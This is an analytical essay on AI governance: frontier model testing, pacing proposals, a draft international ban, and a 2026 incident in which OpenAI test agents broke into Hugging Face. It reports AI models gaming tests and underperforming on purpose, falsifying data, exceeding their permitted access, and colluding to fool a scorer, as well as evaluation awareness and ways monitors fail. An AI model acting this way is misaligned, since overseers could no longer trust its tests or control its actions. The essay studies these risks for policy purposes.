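The weak point is the move from voluntary to compulsory testing. Hassabis says it could follow quickly once the tests were robust, but he doesn't say who would decide whether they were. He told Axios for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. If the companies that pay for it disliked the results, the voluntary period could last a long time. Other critics, quoted at least as often, worry that the rules would suit the companies too well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the largest developers already have the lawyers and security teams to handle a complex certification process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which helps most startups, but any that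 reached the frontier would lose the exemption.

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* also calls for federal testing to prevent harm before it occurs, but under the company's blueprint the developer would still decide whether to release the model. Who decides matters only when a tester objects and the company wants to go ahead. Companies do sometimes hold back voluntarily. OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns at the end of September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). In November the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic cited their own voluntary pauses while asking for stricter rules, Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. These decisions show that a company can block a release and stay in business, but not what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

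### Models that recognise tests

All of these proposals assume that a model's behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour afterwards. Regulators made the same assumption about diesel cars and were wrong. Volkswagen sold millions of them with software that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. The cars passed for years, until researchers measured their exhaust on the road.

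Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, because developers train models on large numbers of graded tasks. Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. His *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) describes models that searched for the grading script during a test and reasoned about what the grader would reward. Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests 1–2% of the time, and some later experimental models did so 20.6% of the time. Covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and fell when they added it, so some good test results occur partly because the model recognises that it is being tested.

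A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes the test. A dangerous model passes 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test and always when it does. If it recognises a share *a* of tests, its chance of passing is

a + 0.1(1 − a)

If the model never recognises tests, a pass reduces the probability that it is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If it recognises half of them, a pass reduces the probability only to about 6%. If it recognises 90%, the probability falls only to about 9%, which leaves little reason to run the test.

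Models probably don't recognise tests at random, so running more tests may not catch a dangerous one. If recognition were random, a dangerous model that recognised half of all tests, and behaved well only in those, would pass 20 independent tests about once in a million attempts. But a scenario that offers a model an easy chance to do something terrible tends to look staged, so models may be best at recognising the tests that matter most. Researchers usually measure recognition by reading a model's written reasoning, and a model could notice a test without writing that down. A superintelligent system might recognise nearly every test its testers could invent.

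### The testing of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Outside testers had examined both its capabilities and its behavior, and they learned much more about its capabilities. The security testing company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded in 59% of attempts at long simulated cyberattacks, compared with 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that criminals or other attackers could use it to pose a meaningful risk to real systems. A capability test shows the least a model can do, because a model can fake failure but not this kind of success. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, from Apollo Research, describes an earlier OpenAI model that deliberately did badly to avoid losing abilities it needed for a goal.

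The tests of Astra's behaviour gave good results that were hard to interpret. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had three days to test a near-final version. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

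The UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage of safety research in its tests. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, however, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Test recognition also makes this bad result harder to interpret, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked this out, it might behave better in reality. The institute was reluctant to rely on that possibility, because in earlier real incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits.

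According to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, OpenAI went ahead with the release even though its testers had said they couldn't judge the model's safety. Her account goes a little further than Apollo's conclusion, which concerned what its tests had shown about alignment. OpenAI also had evidence from its own testing and had added safeguards. Still, nobody outside the company could require it to give Apollo more than three days. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could have asked whether three days was enough, and would have had grounds to act if it found that it wasn't. Hassabis's 30 days would have given testers up to ten times as long.

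### Better evidence

One answer to the objection is to make tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, with Astra taking over at the last step and another AI system simulating the computer's responses. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these runs, far below the rates in Apollo's tests. OpenAI's automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the improvement remained when OpenAI excluded runs where either model mentioned a test. This is better evidence than a staged scenario, but it covers everyday coding and can't show what a model would do with a rare opportunity to seize control of something important.

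Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) goes further, proposing inspection of how the developer trained the model as well as of the finished product. Apollo is mainly worried about scheming, in which an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend while hiding its intentions or abilities. A finished model could conceal scheming only if it chose carefully when to act and its reasoning was too obscure for people to follow. Versions saved earlier in training might be less careful, or their reasoning might be easier to follow.

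Apollo suggests three levels of access. Evaluators could test earlier versions of the model, examine the training data and reward systems, or review a record of what the developer saw during training and how it responded. That record matters because a developer's repairs can hide a problem. If engineers see alarming reasoning and train the model on examples of nicer reasoning, they may remove the bad intention or merely teach the model not to write it down. After enough rounds of repair, an outsider who saw only the final model would struggle to tell which had happened.

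These inspections could run alongside training, so they needn't delay a release. Companies will resist them because training methods are among their most valuable secrets. Apollo suggests beginning with old training runs or small slices of data. It acknowledges that evaluators don't know exactly what to look for, because nobody has yet found a scheming model outside experiments. It also acknowledges that inspection would fail if the scheming were undetectable throughout training. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it plans to carry out such assessments itself, but its reasoning is sound. Anthropic's framework would give evaluators access to the company's most capable models and unredacted reports, but it doesn't mention earlier versions or training data.

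Supporters of a veto can also reply that a release decision needn't be final. Road measurements eventually exposed Volkswagen, and checks on a model in use could likewise expose a misleading test result. OpenAI now runs automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour on all outside use of Astra in which it operates tools. A regulator with the power to restrict a released model could act on the results. For a model whose weights anyone can download, though, only the decision before release matters.

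When tests are inconclusive, as Apollo's were, a strict licensing system would hold the model back until somebody produced better evidence. That would give the company a strong reason to pay for realistic tests and open its training records. But with today's methods, a strict regulator might have to refuse every frontier model, including many that would have done no harm. A sensible rule would demand more evidence as dangerous capabilities grew, since testers can measure those more reliably than good behaviour. It could approve a weak model on limited evidence but hold back a very capable one.

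### Where the aviation model stops

A check at release still comes late for the most dangerous systems. Rodriguez points out that the model already exists by then, so hackers could steal it or it might try to escape. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a developer's own tests. The reports in Anthropic's framework cover risks from internal use, but the framework doesn't make clear whether an agency could forbid that use.

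Aviation also became safe partly through accidents. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, before the FAA grounded the rest. Investigators found the causes, Boeing changed the design, and the aircraft flies today. Even a respected regulator with the power to block the aircraft had approved a fatal fault, and people could still correct it because the accidents left everyone else alive.

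Amodei accepts that his proposal has this limit. He writes that the most powerful AI systems may relatively soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and threaten humanity as a whole rather than only public safety. Governments might then need more aggressive measures. His example is severe biological risk, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the damage could be much greater than from a cyberattack. In June he didn't say what those measures should be, because he thought governments should write rules for the dangers already emerging and prepare to respond faster to new ones. By mid-September he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

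## The case for slowing or prohibiting development

A check at release comes after a company has built the model, so some people want control to start at the training stage. Amodei wants companies to keep building more capable AI, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up, which he calls pacing. Others want governments to prohibit superintelligence until someone can show it would be safe. Amodei rejects that position, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

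### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage, but in which the agents sacrificed themselves for the group and attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

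Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and researchers could have learned little from them about future dangers. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that even one or two extra years, if companies spent them on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

His September essay proposes three steps. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

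Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, whereas an evaluator who works inside a company for months can watch a training run go wrong and see how the engineers respond.

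According to the blogger Mowshowitz, the companies have so far given less access than they promised because they also want to protect their intellectual property. Under the September plan, an evaluator can only verify, report and advise. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 even though Federal Reserve supervisors had found many of its weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that the supervisors hadn't made the bank fix the problems quickly enough.

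### Five principles for a law

Amodei's November essay gives what he calls an early outline of legislation. Mathur describes its five principles in some detail in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

| Principle | What the law would require | What lawmakers would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally | Who decides whether an assessment is good enough |
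| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block release, internal use and training | Which results justify a block |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get employee-like access to judge a company's safety practices | What the company may keep from them |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A much more capable model can't help to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days | What counts as much more capable, and which research counts |
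| Pacing the frontier | Companies can't train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | The thresholds, and how to measure a gain in safety |

This goes well beyond Anthropic's June framework, which left unclear whether an agency could forbid the internal use of a model. Mowshowitz supports the first two principles but doubts they would have much effect. He thinks a company could probably game a risk report if it wanted to, and Anthropic already keeps one safety document for California's SB 53 and another for its own use.

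The speed limit, the newest idea, would apply to recursive self-improvement, which covers a range of activities. At one end, companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data. At the other, an AI would build its successor, which would build the next one, without people intervening or understanding the process. Amodei thinks no company should do that, and he proposes a waiting period to separate the two. An agency could lengthen this period substantially. Companies could still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, once they had cleared it for internal use.

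Enforcing this requires measuring capability. If the wait applied only to big improvements, a company could avoid it by releasing a big improvement to its researchers as several small ones, each just below the threshold. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure based on "perplexity". Perplexity normally measures how well a model predicts text. It is easy to calculate and fairly hard to dispute, but is only indirectly related to how well the model does research. In an online discussion collected in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, one supporter of a speed limit admitted to having no idea how to measure it.

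The exemption for safety work is also hard to apply, because some work, such as teaching a model to check its own reasoning, makes the model both safer and more capable. Someone has to decide whether such a project qualifies, and an embedded evaluator who could see which model ran on which project would be much better placed to decide than an official in Washington.

Even a perfectly enforced waiting period might delay superintelligence only briefly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

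Their two results also give a rough idea of how long a wait Amodei would need. Lengthening the wait from 14 days to 60 adds 89 days of delay, or about 1.9 days for each extra day of waiting. At that rate, delaying superintelligence by one year would require a wait of about six months after every major new model, and a two-year delay would require about a year. So the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is probably too short to gain the time Amodei says he wants, unless the other four principles produce most of the delay or the agency uses its power to extend the wait.

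### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and paused the general release of new frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

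The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless that the company would wait only 14 days per generation of models. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that an AI would escape human control after six more generations, and calculates that the waits would postpone the disaster by 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do.

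Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises a more practical problem, that nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to begin. Its October prospectus had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move the date. But Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so the rise is little evidence of what investors think of safety, though it does suggest that they didn't regard a six-week delay as a serious loss.

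### Slowing now in order to stop later

Paul Christiano makes a different argument for slowing down. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, headed safety at CAISI until 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he gave the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 in a personal capacity. In the text he published with Wiblin, he says that if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, the chance of AI systems taking over would be something like a coin flip. He expects people to be more careful than that, but still considers the risk exceptionally high, including some risk in the next 6 to 12 months. He admits that no quantitative model or comparable set of past events supports these numbers.

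Christiano's evidence is mostly about training. Developers reward models for high scores, and the models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He calls the available fixes promising but partial.

He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when it matters most. To stop in an emergency, companies must be able to protect model weights from theft, officials must be able to recognise the emergency, and rivals must have some reason to believe that everyone else is stopping too. If these preparations take two years and dangerous systems are one year away at the present speed, halving the speed would leave just enough time to finish them.

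Slowing development could help adaptive regulation by giving people more time to set up monitoring and practise their response before superintelligent systems exist. It doesn't give them longer to react once a particular system has failed. This reasoning also makes Christiano's case less dependent on his 50% estimate of the risk, because someone who put the risk at 5% would still want a working way to slow or stop development.

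Christiano's policy proposals include transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a later podcast interview in which he went further than the cautious "probably" of his lectures and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

### The argument for prohibition

People who want a ban usually reason from four premises:

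1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and may soon succeed.
2. Nobody knows a method that would keep such a system under human control.
3. One failure could be final, because people might never regain control.
4. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce a system that dangerous.

Advocates of prohibition conclude that governments should stop development well short of superintelligence and allow it to resume only when someone has shown that it is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the starkest version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they hold that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction.

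Writing in Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, defends the second premise. Engineers grow an AI system from enormous quantities of data rather than writing it line by line, so they can test what it does without knowing how it works. He adds that even if one scientist found a way to control superintelligence, nothing would prevent another company from going ahead without it.

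The second premise is hard to dispute as a description of the present, since leading researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI say much the same. Amodei disagrees about the future. He believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how the company would find out that it was wrong. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from aligning superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI doing much of the research. He thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years.

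*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bases its case for a ban on a 10% chance of extinction, roughly what many experts estimate, rather than on certainty. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They point out that governments routinely impose strict rules, for instance on nuclear power, to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

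### How the draft agreement would work

MIRI's proposed agreement would begin with the United States and China, which would lead a coalition and try to bring in nearly every other country. It would limit computing power and research, because both improve AI.

Members would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's 10^25 threshold, and the EU regulates models above its threshold rather than prohibiting them. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so training it again would be illegal. People could keep using existing models.

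To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Miotti notes that TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced ones, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

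A rough calculation shows what the limit of 16 chips achieves. Running at half its top speed, an H100 performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 8 × 10^15. A secret group with 16 chips would need

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

to reach the prohibited level. It could pass the lower threshold of 10^22 in about two weeks, though, so small violations would be easy to hide.

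The research ban is the most controversial part of the MIRI researchers' proposal, and they say they don't like it either. They include it because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and people could then train it legally without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computation as two years of typical progress.

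The agreement would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, while allowing work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the prohibited research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers, and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. If a country openly broke the rules, members could first use diplomacy and sanctions, and then other means of disrupting its work.

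The MIRI researchers think their proposal would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", but warn that progress in AI could make it less effective. They also say governments don't yet have the political will, so they suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and working up to the full agreement.

The MIRI researchers' technical warning has become more pressing. Their draft treaty concentrates on preventing new training, but they write that if an AI can already automate much of AI research, governments must also control how people use it. According to The Straits Times, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. AI may not yet automate as much research as the MIRI researchers had in mind, but a treaty that let such models run freely inside AI companies would now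 have a large gap.

### Would China win?

Amodei objects to a pause mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He puts the American lead over China at generally 6 to 12 months. The MIRI researchers see this as a reason to include China in a pause from the beginning. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

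A milder slowdown might reduce the American lead over China less than people expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the Americans. Chinese developers learn from American models, copy methods that worked, and skip experiments that failed. When American companies hold back their models, Chinese developers have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, while longer delays before release might even preserve it.

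That supports the kind of pacing Amodei wants, but not a unilateral halt of ten years. To get from one to the other, Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind. The risk is that the pause uses up part of the American lead before anyone knows whether China will agree. Miotti answers the general objection by arguing that no government, including China's, has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own security forces. This is a good reason for China to sign, but it will persuade Chinese leaders only if they believe the danger is real.

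### Lost benefits

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A delay would also lead to deaths. wolajacy (2026) adds in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on enormous investment, which might not return after a pause. wolajacy thinks a pause would probably become an AI winter, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

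If 8 billion people face a 10% chance of extinction, the expected loss is 800 million lives. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even on the very generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from its first day, a delay of up to 13 years would be worthwhile if it removed the risk completely. But on the same assumption, a ten-year halt that only cut the risk from 10% to 5% would save an expected 400 million lives and lose 600 million. The halt looks better if the assumed benefits are more modest or if future generations count. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much safer a pause would make the technology, which nobody can estimate well.

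The draft agreement would keep many of the benefits, because people could still use current models and develop specialised ones for medicine. Supporters of prohibition would worry much less than wolajacy does about a collapse in investment. If researchers later showed how to build superintelligence safely, investors would have an obvious reason to return.

### Who would hold the power

A slowdown can also concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, objected in June that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while trying to stop others from doing the same. He argued that a company that really wanted to slow recursive self-improvement would stop using its own top model for such research and let everyone else have it. Howard doesn't want a slowdown, but his point is fair. Amodei's waiting period partly answers it, since the leading company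 couldn't use its newest model for capabilities research either. Anthropic's pause on general releases makes the problem worse, because a company that keeps a model for itself has an advantage that the public can't see. Embedded evaluators could at least tell the government how large that advantage was.

Prohibition would give governments more power to track chips, inspect data centres and question researchers. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse this power, and suggest multilateral control and narrowly defined powers to limit the danger. Their main reply is that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This comparison is persuasive for superintelligence itself, but less so for a halt that lasts for decades, because people would be under surveillance throughout while superintelligence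 remained hypothetical.

### Rules that suit the companies

Sceptics have long suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger for commercial reasons. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl accuses the big companies of jumping on a "hype train". Bullock criticises Anthropic from the opposite direction. He liked the November essay but, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, said people should judge the company by its lobbying. Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, the narrow October draft, which would also override some state laws.

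Parts of the November essay are against Anthropic's interests. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states could exceed. Amodei also says that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Bullock proposes that someone test Anthropic by writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it, and he predicts that it won't.

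Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, worry that even if Anthropic were sincere, a system that approves models one at a time might let companies continue dangerous development with official approval, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that avoids this by leaving much less to case-by-case judgement. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

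### A pause with conditions

The permanent ban in that bill is a fixed rule, but a pause can be adaptive. Most adaptive schemes proposed for AI let companies proceed until evidence of danger leads officials to tighten the rules, whereas an adaptive pause makes companies wait until evidence of safety leads officials to relax the rules.

Some conditions for tightening the rules would be fairly easy to write down. An agency could lengthen Amodei's waiting period if embedded evaluators found that AI was speeding up research faster than expected, or if a company reported that its agents had escaped from a test. Members of the draft agreement could lower its computing thresholds as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the 10^24 threshold would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 after one year and about 10^23 after two to keep the same limit on capability.

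Conditions for lifting a pause are hard to define. MIRI researchers suggest requiring an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. They would also need to say who decides whether the conditions have been met, and how often, since a pause without scheduled reviews could last because nobody wanted the blame for ending it.

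During a pause, researchers could still monitor and study the models already in use, and each failure they predicted or repaired would count towards the track record that the MIRI researchers ask for. But all this evidence would come from systems weaker than the ones the pause forbids. At some point the monitored project would have to train a more capable model and find out whether the methods still worked.

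## Whether a dangerous failure could be caught and undone in time

Monitoring that starts on release day misses training, testing and internal use, and it doesn't cover a model that is never released. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mostly on an unreleased model.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In the test, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and has to exploit that flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, also a non-profit. They spent six days at OpenAI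 and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use couldn't be exploited. On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, and over the next five days about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of the traffic was about how to fool the program that would score their work. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring program worked. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their assignment.

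According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner* that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. OpenAI's own dates show that it had several earlier chances to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
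| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken over a shared internal service, and it closes the routes it knows about |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
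| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to strange activity in its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents were probably the attackers |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. The company reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI tools. The day after that announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

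OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to recognise that the agents were its own, and the agents did much of their work in 13 hours. One of its teams had first seen agents slip onto the internet in late May, about eight weeks before OpenAI recognised them.

OpenAI says that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had disabled them for the test. In early July, its leaders for incident response also hadn't grasped that agents were talking to one another, although colleagues had seen the message board in May. OpenAI now wants automated monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident, and expects employees to pause the activity if they can't respond quickly enough. These failures are encouraging because a company can fix them without a scientific breakthrough.

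A reporting law might not have helped. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model that carried out most of the break-in. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the break-in as an example. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a model. But developers would have to report only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, and the break-in took place during structured testing.

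The case is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because people recovered from this failure even though they noticed it late. Hugging Face cut the agents off and found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, shut the research models down, and called in outside investigators. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release of Astra while it reviewed its safety practices, and that Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena.

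OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, which excluded the question of whether the company's safeguards had worked. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they used AI models to analyse it. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed these models, and Wijk called the models "very credulous".

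### What changes while people respond

A slow response matters more if AI changes a great deal in the meantime, and AI now does a growing share of its own development. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote 80% of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That figure reveals little about who decides what to try, so Anthropic also compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice compared favorably with the human's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and in 64% by April 2026.

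Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR then worked inside Anthropic until the end of October. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR estimated that speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but was also very unsure of that number. Staff told METR that people still led most of the research, with AI helping. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't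 check the conclusion properly.

Even specialists had expected a smaller speed-up. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so an official who planned around that forecast would have been underprepared.

A short calculation shows why delay matters. Let L be the total time people need to correct a mistake, n + d + r, in months. If some quantity doubles every D months, it grows during the delay by a factor of

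2^(L/D)

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, gives a value for D. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert takes on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. According to METR (2026), time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Its more recent estimate of the doubling time, as reported in May 2026, was about 4.2 months.

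If task length doubles every 4.2 months (D = 4.2), it grows by a factor of about 1.4 during a delay like OpenAI's eight weeks. Over 12 months, the interval between California's reviews of its definitions, it grows by a factor of about 7. The US government has gone about 48 months without settling what counts as a reportable cyber incident, and over that long the factor is about 2,800.

METR's November report didn't include a new doubling time for task length (D). If task length also grew at the doubled pace seen at Anthropic, D would fall to 2.1 months, and task length would grow about 50-fold during a year's delay instead of 7-fold. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speedup, that growth would be between 13-fold and 380-fold. If D fell to one month, task length would grow 4-fold during a two-month delay.

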